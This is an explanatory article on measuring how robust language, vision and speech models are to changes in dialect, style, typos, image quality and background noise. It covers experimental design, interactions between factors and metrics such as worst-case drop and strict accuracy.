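# Robustness of Language and Vision Models to Changes in Dialect, Writing Style, Image Quality and Sound

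## What it means for a model to be robust to changes in its input

Robustness is the degree to which a model keeps performing well when its input changes in ways that should not affect the answer. It is one part of reliability, which *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines as a model's capacity to do its intended job accurately, consistently and robustly, especially under difficult conditions.

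Suppose four users want an assistant with access to their calendars to tell them when Thursday's budget meeting starts. The first types "What time is the budget meeting on Thursday?" The second, who writes in Colloquial Singapore English, types "Budget meeting Thursday what time ah?" The third writes a statement instead of a question, "I've lost track of when Thursday's budget meeting starts". The fourth speaks the first user's question into a phone on a railway platform while a train pulls in. If the calendar has the meeting at two o'clock, the right answer for all four is two o'clock.

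In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) state that an email assistant should return the same answer or carry out the same actions as long as the information sought, the evidence, the names and the intended outcome stay the same. The replies need not match word for word, so the assistant can be chattier with a chattier user, but it should not give a different meeting time.

### The basic terms

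An *input variation* is a change in how an input is worded, pictured or spoken that leaves the correct answer the same. A *factor* is one kind of input variation, such as dialect, formality, brightness or background noise. To test a model, researchers usually take a set of questions with known answers and run the whole set again under a *condition*, which is a particular setting of the factors, such as "Indian English" or "strong blur". The altered version of a single question is a *variant*, and the condition with unaltered inputs is the *baseline*. The *drop* is the baseline score minus the score under a condition, in percentage points. Ideally, each condition differs from the baseline in only one factor, so that a drop has only one possible cause.

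Percentage points are not the only way to express a loss, and the choice can change which model looks worse. Chen and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on ToolTalk, a set of conversations in which an assistant has to call the right software tools. With the original wording gpt-5.6-terra succeeded in 52.7% of conversations, and it lost 22.4 points when the users' requests became indirect. The smaller gpt-5.4-mini started at 37.3% and lost 19.7 points. In points, then, the larger model lost more. The relative loss divides each drop by its own baseline:

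relative loss = (baseline score − score under the condition) / baseline score

By this measure, gpt-5.6-terra lost about 43% of its successes and gpt-5.4-mini about 53%, which reverses their order. Both figures are correct. The drop in points is the number of extra failures per hundred requests, which is what a user notices. The relative loss is the net share of previously working cases that stopped working, and the same drop in points produces a larger relative loss when the baseline is low. For example, a five-point drop from a baseline of ten is a 50% loss. Reporting the drop in points with the baseline lets a reader work out both.

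Qiu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models under Distribution Shift*, used the relative formula to compare 12 image-and-text models of that period. Following earlier work, they treated the model whose score drops less as more robust, even if the other model still scores higher after the change. Robustness is separate from accuracy. For example, a model that guesses at random is not useful, even though its expected drop is zero under every condition.

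### Distribution shift

The usual explanation for a drop in performance is *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The literature distinguishes three kinds of shift by what changes and what stays the same. In the definitions that follow, x is the input and y is the correct answer.

In a *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the rule that links an input to its correct answer, p(y|x), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. Only the contrast and brightness differ, so the correct label for a pedestrian is the same.

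In a *label shift*, the distribution of correct answers, p(y), changes, but the distribution of inputs for each answer, p(x|y), stays the same. A program that sorts customer emails faces a label shift when refund requests rise from a tenth of the mail to half of it after a product recall.

In a *concept shift*, the rule p(y|x) itself changes. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes a word that signaled a negative opinion until speakers adopted it as slang for something good. The same sentence then has the opposite correct label.

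Most input variation is covariate shift, because the wording, picture or sound changes while the correct answer stays the same. According to *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, language models handle mild covariate shifts fairly well because their training data is very broad, but their performance can drop abruptly under severe ones, such as a switch to another language or to highly specialised jargon.

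The exceptions matter to anyone who builds a test. To table a proposal means to put it up for discussion in British English but to set it aside in American English, so the correct response to "Please table the budget item" depends on who wrote it. A model that learned mainly from American text faces a concept shift when a British user sends this request, and a tester who kept the American answer key would mark the right action as a failure. Similarly, if an image is blurred enough to wipe out the number on a house, the correct answer becomes "unreadable", and the image is no longer a variant of the original.

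The term "distribution shift" is also applied loosely to current models, because outsiders rarely know what the training data contained. Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024), in *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling*, argue that a language model always models the varieties of language represented in its training text, even when nobody has described them. A model trained on a large part of the web has presumably seen some Indian English, though less than American English. A test measures a drop in performance, and attributing that drop to distribution shift is often a guess. Qiu and colleagues were careful to describe their constructed typos and blurs as simulated shifts, which are a good starting point because they are precisely defined and easy to apply. Whether such simulations predict results on newly collected data is a separate question.

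### Dialect, style and error

Two people can word a request differently because they come from different places, one is in a hurry, or one mistyped. Grieve and colleagues define a *dialect* by the social background of the people who use it, such as their nation, region, class or ethnicity. They contrast it with *register*, which depends on the situation, as when the same person phones a friend and then writes a job application. Chen and colleagues use *style* to mean how a writer presents a request, for instance directly or indirectly, formally or casually, briefly or at length. Speakers of a single dialect, such as Nigerian English, can use any of these styles.

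A drop in performance on a dialect raises a question of fairness that a drop on verbose requests usually does not, because dialect is much less a matter of choice than style. If an assistant fails on rambling requests, its maker can reasonably advise users to be brief. It would be less reasonable to advise users from Lagos to stop writing the way people there write.

Plain errors differ from both dialect and style, though testers have sometimes grouped them with dialect. *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation* (Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens, 2025) shows one question in three forms. The original is "How do I hire an ethical hacker?" The dialect form is "How do I hire me an ethical hacker?", where the extra "me" follows a regular grammatical pattern of some American dialects. The third form, "Hjw fo I hie an ehtical hacker?", contains typing errors that follow no grammatical pattern.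 Chen and colleagues also separate errors from dialect, using a non-grammatical condition made up of learner-like mistakes that they deliberately tied to no speech community. The text alone doesn't always show which kind of variation is present, since "doin" could be dialect, a casual style or a typo.

A model should not ignore form altogether, because some tasks depend on it, as Wegmann and colleagues point out. A program that judges whether two texts have the same author should use the fact that one has "learned" and the other "learnt". Robustness is therefore always relative to a task, since a change of spelling that counts as a change of content for a question about authorship is only an input variation for a question about meetings.

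### Ordinary variation and attack

An attacker also alters inputs, but searches for a change that makes the model fail. The attacker may try thousands of wordings and keep the one that works, or use the model's internal values to compute a change to the pixels too faint for a person to notice. Fog, cheap microphones and regional grammar are not chosen to exploit a particular model's weaknesses. Yang and colleagues therefore discuss attacks under security and give distribution shift its own chapter.

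The same misspelling can appear in an attack or in ordinary writing, but an attacker chooses it to make the model fail. An attacker needs only one input that works, so researchers who study attacks ask whether such an input exists and how hard it is to find. For ordinary variation, it is more useful to measure how often a model fails on the inputs that people really produce. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. The term *input variation* covers only ordinary variation.

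### How the input reaches the model

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into *tokens*, pieces drawn from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up a list of numbers for each token. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) explain in *TokSuite* that most tokenizers get their vocabulary by counting how often strings occur. In the most common method, the program starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair until the vocabulary is full. Frequent strings end up as one token and rare ones are split into fragments. A tokenizer built on web text may have a token for the typo "teh", while one built on edited prose probably will not. Wegmann and colleagues give the example of "doing", which might be one token, and "doin", which might be split into "do" and "in", so that the model has to reassemble the word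 from its parts.

*Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) reports that models generally did better on inputs in which no word was split into several tokens. That alone proves little, because rare words are split more often and are also harder. Altıntaş and colleagues used a stronger design, training 14 models of about a billion parameters each that were identical except for the tokenizer. They found that two unconventional tokenizers, one of which works on single bytes, made models substantially more robust than standard tokenizers did. Their models are very small by current standards, but the differences can only have come from the tokenizer and its effects on training.

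A *vision-language model*, which takes images and text and answers in text, commonly cuts the picture into a grid of small squares called patches. Anthropic's developer guide *Vision* gives the patch size for its Claude models as 28 by 28 pixels. The system shrinks large images first, so small print loses detail before the model processes it. On Claude 4.7 and later models, a picture of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels is reduced to 2,576 by 1,449. The guide also warns against blur and notes that heavy JPEG compression can make text hard to read. Where a detail falls on the grid also matters. The AllSpark Team's *ResVision* (2026) examined the image encoder of Qwen3.8, which merges patches into visual tokens of 32 by 32 pixels, and found that it largely loses patterns finer than about 42 pixels per repetition. In one photograph, a shoe has four white stripes. At the original size, the stripes spanned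 two tokens and the model counted three. When the whole photograph was enlarged four times, they spanned eight tokens and the model counted four, although enlarging a picture adds no information.

Models differ in how they process images and sound. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes an open Swiss model that converts images and sound into entries from fixed lists, with 131,072 codes for images and 4,096 for audio, and then handles these much as it handles text tokens. Other models use a separate image encoder, or take in raw image patches and raw audio almost directly. Blur may cause problems at a different stage in each design, so a result for one is weak evidence about another.

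Systems process speech in one of two main ways, both described in OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents*. In a chained pipeline, one model transcribes the speech, a language model works on the transcript and a third model speaks the reply. In the direct approach, a single model interprets the audio itself. The language model in a pipeline gets only the words. *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that recognition errors carry over into every later stage, and that tone of voice and overlapping talk are lost. However, people can inspect the transcript. A direct system turns sound into tokens without transcribing it. The model in *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026), for example, takes audio at 16,000 samples a second, computes the strength of each frequency band in overlapping 25-millisecond slices, and produces 25 audio tokens per second of speech.

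Whether a system transcribes speech first or processes the audio directly affects which changes harm it. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), accented speech cut task completion in transcript pipelines by 10 points on average, while no speech-to-speech model lost a significant amount of accuracy. But when a babble of other voices was added behind the speaker in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026), pipelines built on the speech recogniser Whisper held up better than every direct model tested.

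### What one average score hides

Most benchmarks present each task in one standard wording, as Chen and colleagues observe, and report the share of correct answers. Suppose an assistant correctly answers 92% of 900 requests in standard English and 72% of 100 requests in a dialect. Its overall score is 90%, even though it fails dialect speakers three and a half times as often as everyone else. A benchmark in standard English alone would report 92% and would not reveal the problem. Grieve and colleagues call this a quality-of-service harm and expect it wherever a group's language is under-represented in the training data.

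An average score can also hide that a model is unreliable for a single user. If rewording the questions turns 50 right answers wrong and 50 wrong answers right, the score stays the same, but a user who asks the same question in two ways may get two different answers. In practice, the result is models that do well on curated benchmarks but often fail unpredictably in use, as Ni and Goyal describe in *Shift Happens*, a session at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML.

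A buyer who compares products only by their average score on clean inputs can choose the wrong one. In a sentiment classification test from *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, a Gemini model scored 90.4% on clean recordings, two points higher than a pipeline that works from transcripts. When background babble was as loud as the speaker, Gemini's score fell to 80.2%, while the pipeline lost only 2.6 points and came out 5.6 points ahead.

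## Changing one factor at a time

A *one-factor-at-a-time test* runs the same items under a baseline and under a series of conditions that each differ from it in one factor. Ordinary usage data rarely allows this comparison. If an assistant does worse for customers in Lagos than for customers in London, dialect is only one possible cause, because the two groups may also differ in the products they ask about, the length of their messages or the age of their phones. *Style over Substance?* (2026), a study of language models as peer reviewers, notes that scientific papers with different writing styles usually also differ in research content and quality. Its experiments therefore use versions of the same papers, rewritten under a shared set of rules that forbid changes to the content.

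### The procedure

Testers should choose factors that match the expected use. A bank in Singapore that plans a telephone assistant needs to test Singapore English, compressed phone audio and background voices, but not image brightness. For each factor, the tester picks levels, such as mild and strong noise, within the range that customers will produce. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, advises researchers to commit to their conditions before seeing any results and then to report every condition, including those with unfavourable results. Otherwise they can pick the conditions that suit their claim.

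The tester then fixes the baseline and makes a variant of every item for every condition. Skipping items that are hard to alter would leave a condition with a different, and perhaps easier, set of items.

When one factor changes, everything else stays the same: the model version, the instructions around each question, the tools, the answer format, the grader and the sampling settings. If the baseline prompt asks for a single letter and the dialect prompt allows a free answer, either change could explain a drop in the score. Fixing the random seed helps, but Krishnamachari notes that parallel hardware can produce different results from the same seed, and a hosted model may not offer a seed. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) ran each altered benchmark question only once, so it treats the variation it measured as an upper limit on what the alterations caused. Running the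 baseline several times shows how much the score varies when nothing is changed. The order of the runs should also be random, because a tester who runs the baseline on Monday and the noisy condition on Friday cannot tell the effect of noise from that of a model update on Wednesday.

Finally, the tester compares the model's answers to the original and changed versions of each item. This reveals answers that changed in opposite directions and cancelled out in the average score. It also removes differences in difficulty between items from the comparison, so significance tests can detect smaller drops.

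Some factors do not allow exact pairing. A program can add noise to a recording, but it cannot change the speaker's age. *InterBias-SV* (Kamel, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates manipulations of the sound from differences between groups of speakers. To compare groups, a tester has to record different people saying the same sentences and match the recordings as closely as possible in everything else.

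### The control rewrite

When a language model rewrites a request in a formal style, it also changes other features of the text. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) compared personal stories with rewrites by models from three providers. The rewrites had fewer function words (such as "the" and "of") and fewer first-person pronouns, but longer words, more punctuation and a more varied vocabulary. Telling the models to preserve the writer's voice reduced these shifts by about a third but did not change their direction. So if an assistant does worse on formal rewrites, the cause may be the formality or something else the rewriting changed.

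A *control rewrite* helps to separate these causes. The same model rewords each item into plain language with no marked style. If the original items score 90%, the control rewrites 88% and the formal rewrites 80%, then rewriting alone accounts for about 2 points of the 10-point drop and formality for the other 8. Chen and colleagues used control rewrites in their email-assistant study and found a significant loss in only one of 12 comparisons with the original wording.

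Rewriting can also make a question easier. Romanou and colleagues found that paraphrases by GPT-4o did little harm to most models' scores and occasionally raised those of open-weight models. One possible explanation they give is that a model's paraphrases standardise the language. In that case, a tester who compares formal rewrites only with the originals will underestimate how much formality lowers scores, because the easier wording offsets part of the drop.

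A random alteration can serve as the control when testing small changes to individual words. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) compared polite, toxic and random changes to prompts on seven models. In six of them, the random changes reduced accuracy more than the mildly toxic ones. GPT-5-nano, for example, lost 6.87% of its baseline accuracy with random changes and 2.75% with mildly toxic ones. Without the random condition, the 2.75% loss would have looked like sensitivity to rudeness.

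Images and sound need controls as well. If a synthesiser produces the accented speech, the control is speech in the baseline accent from the same synthesiser, since the model may perform worse on synthetic voices in general. If the software that blurs a picture also saves it as a new JPEG, the control is the unblurred picture saved in the same way.

### Checking that the answer has not changed

A variant is valid only if the answer key still applies to it. For example, casually rewriting "Which reports are due by Thursday?" as "which reports are due thursday" drops the word "by", so a report due on Tuesday no longer belongs in the answer. A model that reads the rewrite correctly will leave that report out, and the grader will mark the answer wrong. If 8% of the variants contain an error like this, a model that answers 90% of questions correctly in any wording will score about 83%, and the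 seven-point drop will come from the test rather than the model.

The simplest safeguard is a program that confirms that every name, number and date in the original also appears in the variant. This catches a wrong date but not the missing "by", so testers often use a language model to check whether the two versions request the same thing. Romanou and colleagues count a variant as valid if the expected answer is the same and no information needed to answer is missing. Their judge model checked 100 items for each combination of benchmark and alteration, and three annotators also labelled samples of the riskiest kinds, such as typos and merged words. All the crucial information survived in 99.8% of the judged cases. However, GPT-4o both wrote the paraphrases and served as a judge of them, and a model may overlook its own mistakes, so human checks remain important.

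Another automatic check uses *entailment*. One statement entails another if the first cannot be true while the second is false. "The meeting is on Thursday at two" entails "The meeting is on Thursday", but not the reverse. A classifier that checks only whether the original entails the variant would accept a variant that has lost the time, so testers check both directions. Since a question is neither true nor false, testers first turn it into a statement, for instance by combining it with its answer.

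Human readers catch errors that a program can miss. *Say It Another Way* (2025) lists paraphrases that its annotators agreed were faulty. In one, a GPT model asked to change the prepositions in a sentence turned "The family with young kids" into "The family alongside young kids", which no longer means that the children belong to the family. Chen and colleagues combine several of these methods, with separate checks for facts, intent, style and whether a person would plausibly type the request.

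Degrading images or sound leaves the wording of a question unchanged but may remove the evidence needed to answer it. The most direct check is to have people try to answer. In *Modality Fault Lines*, Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this with 273 questions that come with text, sound, and images or video. Annotators answered from the corrupted material before seeing the official answer, then judged whether the official answer was still defensible. It was defensible for 99.3% of the clean items, but for only 84.8% of those with the most harmful combination of damaged text, pictures and sound.

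That combination also made the task harder for people. The annotators' accuracy against the official answers fell from 96.7% on clean items to 76.2%. When Kang and colleagues kept only the items that people could still answer and whose official answer still held, people lost 4.6 points compared with the clean versions, while the models lost 15.5. The added difficulty of the task does not explain this difference of about 11 points.

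Rejecting unreadable variants can bias the result in the models' favour, though. When grey patches cover most of a picture, a question can still be answered only if it needed little of the picture. At the strongest setting, annotators rejected 83% of the pictures with covered areas and 56% of the recordings with muted passages. The remaining items were probably easier than average. Comparing them with the full baseline understates the drop and can even make it look like a gain. It is fairer to compare them with the baseline versions of the same items, and the rejection rate should be reported with the result.

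### What the test costs and what it misses

With *k* factors at *L* levels each, counting the unaltered level, the number of conditions is:

one factor at a time: 1 + *k*(*L* − 1)

every combination: *L*^*k*

Testing five factors with three levels each takes 1 + 5 × 2 = 11 conditions, including the baseline, if only one factor changes at a time. Testing every combination takes 3^5 = 243. With 400 test items, the first design requires 4,400 model runs and the second 97,200. A sixth three-level factor would add 2 conditions to the first design and 486 to the second.

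The small test leaves out every combination of factors, although people often produce several at once. A caller with an unfamiliar accent may well be standing in a noisy street. Suppose a voice assistant has these scores:

| | Baseline accent | Unfamiliar accent |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 90 | 84 |
| Noisy | 86 | 70 |

Noise alone costs 4 points and the accent alone costs 6. If the two drops simply added up, the score with both would be 90 − 4 − 6 = 80. The actual score is 70. The missing 10 points are the *interaction*, the part of a combined effect that the separate effects do not add up to:

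interaction = score with both − (score with noise + score with accent − baseline)

In this example, the result is 70 − (86 + 84 − 90) = −10. A tester who changed one factor at a time would never measure the lower right cell, and if they added up the separate effects, they would expect half as many extra failures as callers experience.

Two changes together can reduce accuracy by more or less than the sum of their separate effects. A listener who misses a sound because of noise can often guess the word from the sounds around it, but if the accent makes those sounds unfamiliar as well, the guess fails, and the combined loss is larger than the sum. The combined loss is smaller than the sum when both changes cause errors on the same items, because each item is counted as an error only once.

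The size of an interaction also depends on the scale, as Kamel and colleagues point out. A tester could subtract the points lost to each factor, or assume that each factor preserves a fixed share of the correct answers. For the voice assistant, the second method predicts 90 × (86/90) × (84/90), or about 80.3, which is nearly the same as the result of subtraction. The methods differ more when the drops are large. Two separate drops of 50 points from a baseline of 90 would give an impossible score of −10 by subtraction, but about 18 by multiplication. Before calling a combination better or worse than expected, a tester needs to state the scale and check that the predicted score is possible.

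### Full and fractional factorial designs

A *full factorial design* tests every combination of the factors' levels. *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026) uses one to study manipulative prompts. It crosses two system prompt settings with the presence or absence of four features in the user's wording: directive control, personal insults, conditional approval and denial of reality. This makes 2 × 2^4 = 32 conditions, all run on the same tasks.

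Such a design reveals interactions and also measures each factor's effect better. In the voice example, noise lowers the score by 4 points with the baseline accent and by 14 with the unfamiliar one, an average of 9. The one-factor-at-a-time test would find only the 4-point drop, which is accurate for callers with the baseline accent but much too low for callers with the unfamiliar one.

In a *fractional factorial design*, the tester runs only a chosen part of the grid. *Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025) describes a chemistry experiment that tests four factors in eight runs instead of 16. The same plan can test a voice assistant on noise, accent, fast speech and phone compression, each either absent or present. The tester runs all eight combinations of noise, accent and fast speech, and adds compression whenever an odd number of these three is present. The eight conditions are then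 the baseline, the six pairs of factors, and all four factors together. No condition has just one factor, but the tester can still estimate the average effect of noise by comparing the four conditions that have it with the four that do not.

Testing only half of the combinations makes some effects impossible to separate. In this plan, the interaction between noise and accent cannot be distinguished from the interaction between fast speech and compression, and the other two-way interactions are paired in the same way. Two-way interactions do not distort the estimated average effects of single factors, though three-way interactions still could. A half-size design therefore works well for estimating average effects across mixed conditions, but poorly for finding which pair of factors is dangerous.

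Adding a few conditions to a one-factor-at-a-time test is often the better compromise. According to the statistician Cuthbert Daniel, one-at-a-time experiments are efficient when random error is small compared with the expected effects, but interactions can bias their estimates. Small additions to the plan can separate the interactions from the effects of single factors. In the voice example, one extra condition with noise and accent together is enough to calculate their interaction. For five factors at three levels, adding all ten pairs at their strongest levels raises the total from 11 conditions to 21, still far below the 243 needed to test every combination.

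An adaptive version of the one-at-a-time method keeps each change that improves the result before moving on to the next factor. *A role for "one-factor-at-a-time" experimentation in parameter design* compared this method with orthogonal arrays, a family of designs that includes fractional factorials, in simulations based on 27 published full factorial experiments. The adaptive method tended to find better settings when random error was small or interactions were strong. To find a harmful combination, a tester could instead keep each change that lowers the score, although this may not lead to the worst combination.

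A full factorial design is worth running for two or three factors that often occur together, or when each run takes little compute. With more factors, a sensible approach is to vary them one at a time, then test combinations of those that caused a drop, along with any pair that is common in use. Common pairs are worth testing even if each factor causes only a small drop alone, because a factor that is harmless by itself can still be harmful in combination.

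### Matched configurations in phone apps

When the grid is too large to cover, a tester can sample from it. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, did this for AI agents that operate phone apps by looking at screenshots and tapping. Their benchmark, DigiWorld, contains 15 Android apps and 387 task templates, such as sending money to a contact. Four factors vary independently: the details of the task, the data stored in the app, the visual theme (such as light or dark mode) and the screen on which the agent starts. Together they give more than 3.2 million configurations. Automatic checks exclude configurations in which the task is impossible, such as a transfer that exceeds the account balance, or already complete at the start. Sampling kept the test to 7,740 attempts per model.

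To isolate the effect of one factor, they compared pairs of configurations that differ only in that factor, for example in the theme. They then averaged the size of the difference in success rate over all pairs, which gives the *mean absolute deviation*, or MAD:

MAD = (1/|P|) × Σ |p₁ − p₂|

where P is the set of matched pairs, and p₁ and p₂ are the success rates within a pair. In tests from April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had an average MAD of 0.186 for the task details, 0.171 for the stored data, 0.161 for the theme and 0.144 for the starting screen. A change of theme alone thus went along with a difference of 16 percentage points on average, from 5 points in one shopping app to 31 in the video app. Across Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, the values for all four factors ranged from 0.09 to 0.21, and no factor was always the most important.

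These figures can't be read as drops in performance, because no theme serves as the baseline and the formula ignores whether a change helped or hurt. Chance also contributes to them. An agent that succeeds half the time under both themes would still show an average difference of about 13 points if each rate came from 20 attempts. Only the theme and the starting screen are input variations in the strict sense, since a different amount or contact list changes what the agent has to do. The method's advantage over a one-factor-at-a-time test is that it measures the effect of a theme across many tasks, data sets and starting screens instead of at a single baseline.

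D'Oro and colleagues also show why a single fixed setting makes a poor baseline for agents. They recorded successful runs by Claude Opus 4.6, then used a script to repeat the same taps and keystrokes without using any input from the screen. On OSWorld, a benchmark in which each task always starts from the same state, the script succeeded in 71.1% of tasks and the model in 70.6%. On DigiWorld, the script succeeded in 6.9% and the model in 45.7%. If an agent has memorised the right actions for a fixed setting, its baseline is inflated, and part of any drop when the setting changes reflects the loss of this advantage.

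### What happens when corruptions combine

Kang and colleagues tested 14 models on 14 kinds of corruption, one at a time, and then combined corruptions on four of the models. For the combinations below, they deleted words, added visual noise and muted part of the sound at different strengths. The table compares the average scores, in percent, with the scores predicted by adding the drops from each corruption alone.

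| Model | Text and image: predicted | Text and image: actual | All three: predicted | All three: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.2 | 76.7 | 68.0 | 78.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 59.9 | 71.4 | 54.1 | 76.8 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 65.9 | 66.8 | 64.2 | 66.8 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 59.3 | 64.7 | 56.5 | 68.2 |

Every combined score is higher than its prediction. The same is true on average for the combinations of sound with only text or only images, although the difference is not statistically significant for five of the 16 averages. Taken at face value, the corruptions do less damage together than the total of what they do separately, as expected if they tend to make models fail on the same items.

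However, for three of the four models in the table, muting part of the sound on top of the other two corruptions raised the score. Muting is unlikely to help a model answer. The scores probably rose because annotators had rejected unreadable variants, including 19% of the recordings at the milder muting level and 35% at the stronger one, which left the easier questions. The comparison of text and image is more trustworthy because annotators kept about 98% of the noisy pictures. In that comparison, the interaction ranged from 0.9 to 11.5 points and was significant only for Gemini 3 Flash.

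With heavy visual noise, all 14 models scored 0.5 to 3.6 points lower when a few words were missing than when many were. Kang and colleagues suggest that models may rely more on the picture once the text is visibly broken, but they cannot confirm this from their data. Changing only one factor at a time could not have revealed this pattern in the scores.

Kamel and colleagues studied interactions in speaker verification, where a system decides whether two recordings come from the same person. They measured the *equal error rate*, the error rate at the threshold where the system accepts impostors as often as it rejects genuine speakers. A higher rate is worse, so a positive interaction here means that two changes together do more damage than the sum of their separate effects. For models trained to recognise speakers, the average interaction was 0.3 percentage points for age group with audio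 compression and 0.9 points for emotional speech with noise. These averages suggest that the effects nearly add up, but individual results for emotion and noise ranged from −5.9 to +13.9 points, so some combinations were much worse than expected from the separate effects.

Kamel and colleagues interpret such a figure as an interaction only if all four scores come from the same population and comparable recordings, and each score was measured rather than filled in from the baseline. They acknowledge that outsiders cannot verify the matching because the published data do not identify individual recordings. They also found that an older version of their software returned the original audio when compression failed. Such an error makes the altered condition identical to the baseline, so the model appears perfectly robust. It is therefore worth listening to a sample of the altered recordings before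 the test.

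## Measuring the average loss and the worst loss

After scoring a model under every condition, the tester has to summarize the scores in a few numbers, and the choice of numbers can decide whether the model passes. Suppose a company tests an assistant on 100 questions, and it answers 90 correctly in the original wording. The company then rewrites every question in four ways. The assistant gets 86 right in casual wording, 88 in formal wording, 84 with typing errors and 62 in Colloquial Singapore English. The drops are 4, 2, 6 and 28 points.

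### The average loss

mean drop = baseline − average score under the conditions

The four scores average 80, so the mean drop is 10 points. If customers use the four forms equally often, the company should expect ten extra failures per hundred such requests. A manager needs this figure to work out how many calls human staff will have to take over, but it doesn't show how much worse the assistant does for speakers of Singapore English. Three of the four drops are well below 10 points and the fourth is nearly 30, yet the mean drop would be the same if the assistant had scored 80 under every condition.

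retention ratio = average score under the conditions / baseline

Here the ratio is 80/90, or 0.89, so the assistant keeps 89% of its baseline performance. The ratio equals 1 minus the relative loss. For Singapore English alone, it is 62/90, or 0.69.

### The worst condition and the worst group

worst-case drop = largest value of (baseline − score under a condition)

In the example, the worst-case drop is 28 points. A buyer who has promised every customer a minimum level of service should look at this number first, because it measures the drop for the customers whose results fall furthest below the baseline.

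*Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest accuracy over a set of groups, usually groups of users:

worst-group accuracy = smallest value of (correct answers for a group / questions from that group)

If the four conditions stand for four groups of customers, the worst-group accuracy is 62%. This measure needs neither a baseline nor matched variants, so a tester can also calculate it from ordinary usage data, in which each group asks its own questions. It can reveal low accuracy in groups that are too small to move the overall average. However, a low figure may only mean that one group asks harder questions. The result also depends on how the tester defines the groups. If the company put its Singapore English speakers and an equal number of formal writers into one group, that group would score 75%, which would become the new worst-group accuracy.

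### Whether the same questions fail

The measures so far use only the total score under each condition. Two others look at each question across all its variants:

strict accuracy = questions answered correctly in every variant / all questions

any-variant accuracy = questions answered correctly in at least one variant / all questions

The four failure totals do not determine strict accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly in every variant. Out of 100 questions, the assistant failed 14 in casual wording, 12 in formal wording, 16 with typing errors and 38 in Singapore English. If all the questions that failed in the first three variants are among the 38, strict accuracy is 62%. If no question failed twice, 80 questions failed once and strict accuracy is only 20%. If failures were independent, it would be 0.86 × 0.88 × 0.84 × 0.62, or about 39%. Hard questions tend to fail in several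 variants, so the true figure probably lies between 39% and 62%, but the tester can only find out by saving each question's result for every variant.

Any-variant accuracy moves the other way. It is 88% if the failures overlap completely and 100% if no question failed twice.

Errors are easier to fix when they fall on the same questions. If an assistant has a strict accuracy of 62% on 100 questions, the company can study the 38 problem questions or pass them to staff. At 20%, 80 questions fail for somebody, so there is no short list to fix. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, make the same distinction between two equally accurate agents, one that always fails on the same tasks and one that fails on different tasks in each run. Developers can debug the first agent and put guardrails around it.

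Strict accuracy matters to people who cannot know which wording works, and to an organisation that must treat two customers with the same case alike. Any-variant accuracy is mainly useful to developers. A model with an any-variant accuracy of 100% and a strict accuracy of 20% evidently can answer the questions, so the developer should improve how it handles wording before adding knowledge. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) calls strict accuracy "reliable capability" and any-variant accuracy "latent capability", and recommends reporting both with the expected accuracy over paraphrases.

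A high any-variant accuracy is of little use to a user, who would have to ask four times and then guess which answer was right. Lucky guesses also inflate the score. On four-option questions with four variants each, a model that guesses at random, separately for each variant, gets at least one variant right on 68% of the questions.

### How widespread the bad conditions are

A worst-case drop of 28 points could come from one troublesome condition or be typical of many. The *severe-loss share* separates these cases:

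severe-loss share = conditions with a drop of at least *t* points / all conditions

With a threshold *t* of 10 points, 25% of the conditions are severe. With a threshold of 5 points, typing errors also count and the share rises to 50%. The tester therefore has to choose the threshold before seeing the scores, ideally based on the largest loss that is acceptable for the product. This measure helps someone decide whether a product needs a single repair or is not ready at all. However, a drop of 11 points counts the same as a drop of 60.

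The *mean of the worst tenth* takes the size of the drops into account. The tester sorts the conditions by drop and averages the largest tenth. With only four conditions, a tenth is less than one condition, so the result is the worst-case drop of 28. If the company extends the test to 40 conditions and the four largest drops are 28, 20, 14 and 10 points, the mean of the worst tenth is 18. A competitor's assistant with drops of 28, 27, 26 and 25 has the same worst-case drop but a mean of 26.5, and leaves far more users with poor service. Banks use the same measure, called expected shortfall, to describe their losses on their worst days. The mean of the worst tenth is less sensitive to a single odd condition than the worst-case drop is, but it still excludes the mild conditions that dominate an ordinary average.

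### HELM and the worst prompt

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), or HELM, brought worst-case scoring to a large public benchmark of language models. It covered 30 models from 12 organisations, including OpenAI's davinci and the open model BLOOM. To measure robustness, the HELM researchers altered each question in several ways, such as adding misspellings, and gave the model its lowest score on any version of the question. They then averaged these lowest scores over all questions.

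When answers are either right or wrong, this average is the strict accuracy. HELM's rule would therefore give the company's assistant a score between 20 and 62, depending on how much its failures overlap. The result can never exceed the score under the worst condition, because a question answered correctly in every version is also answered correctly in that one. *Defining AI Agents*, a survey by Lassiter and Bent (2026), gives a version of this rule for agents that takes each task's worst result under any perturbation, along with a formula that averages the results over all perturbations.

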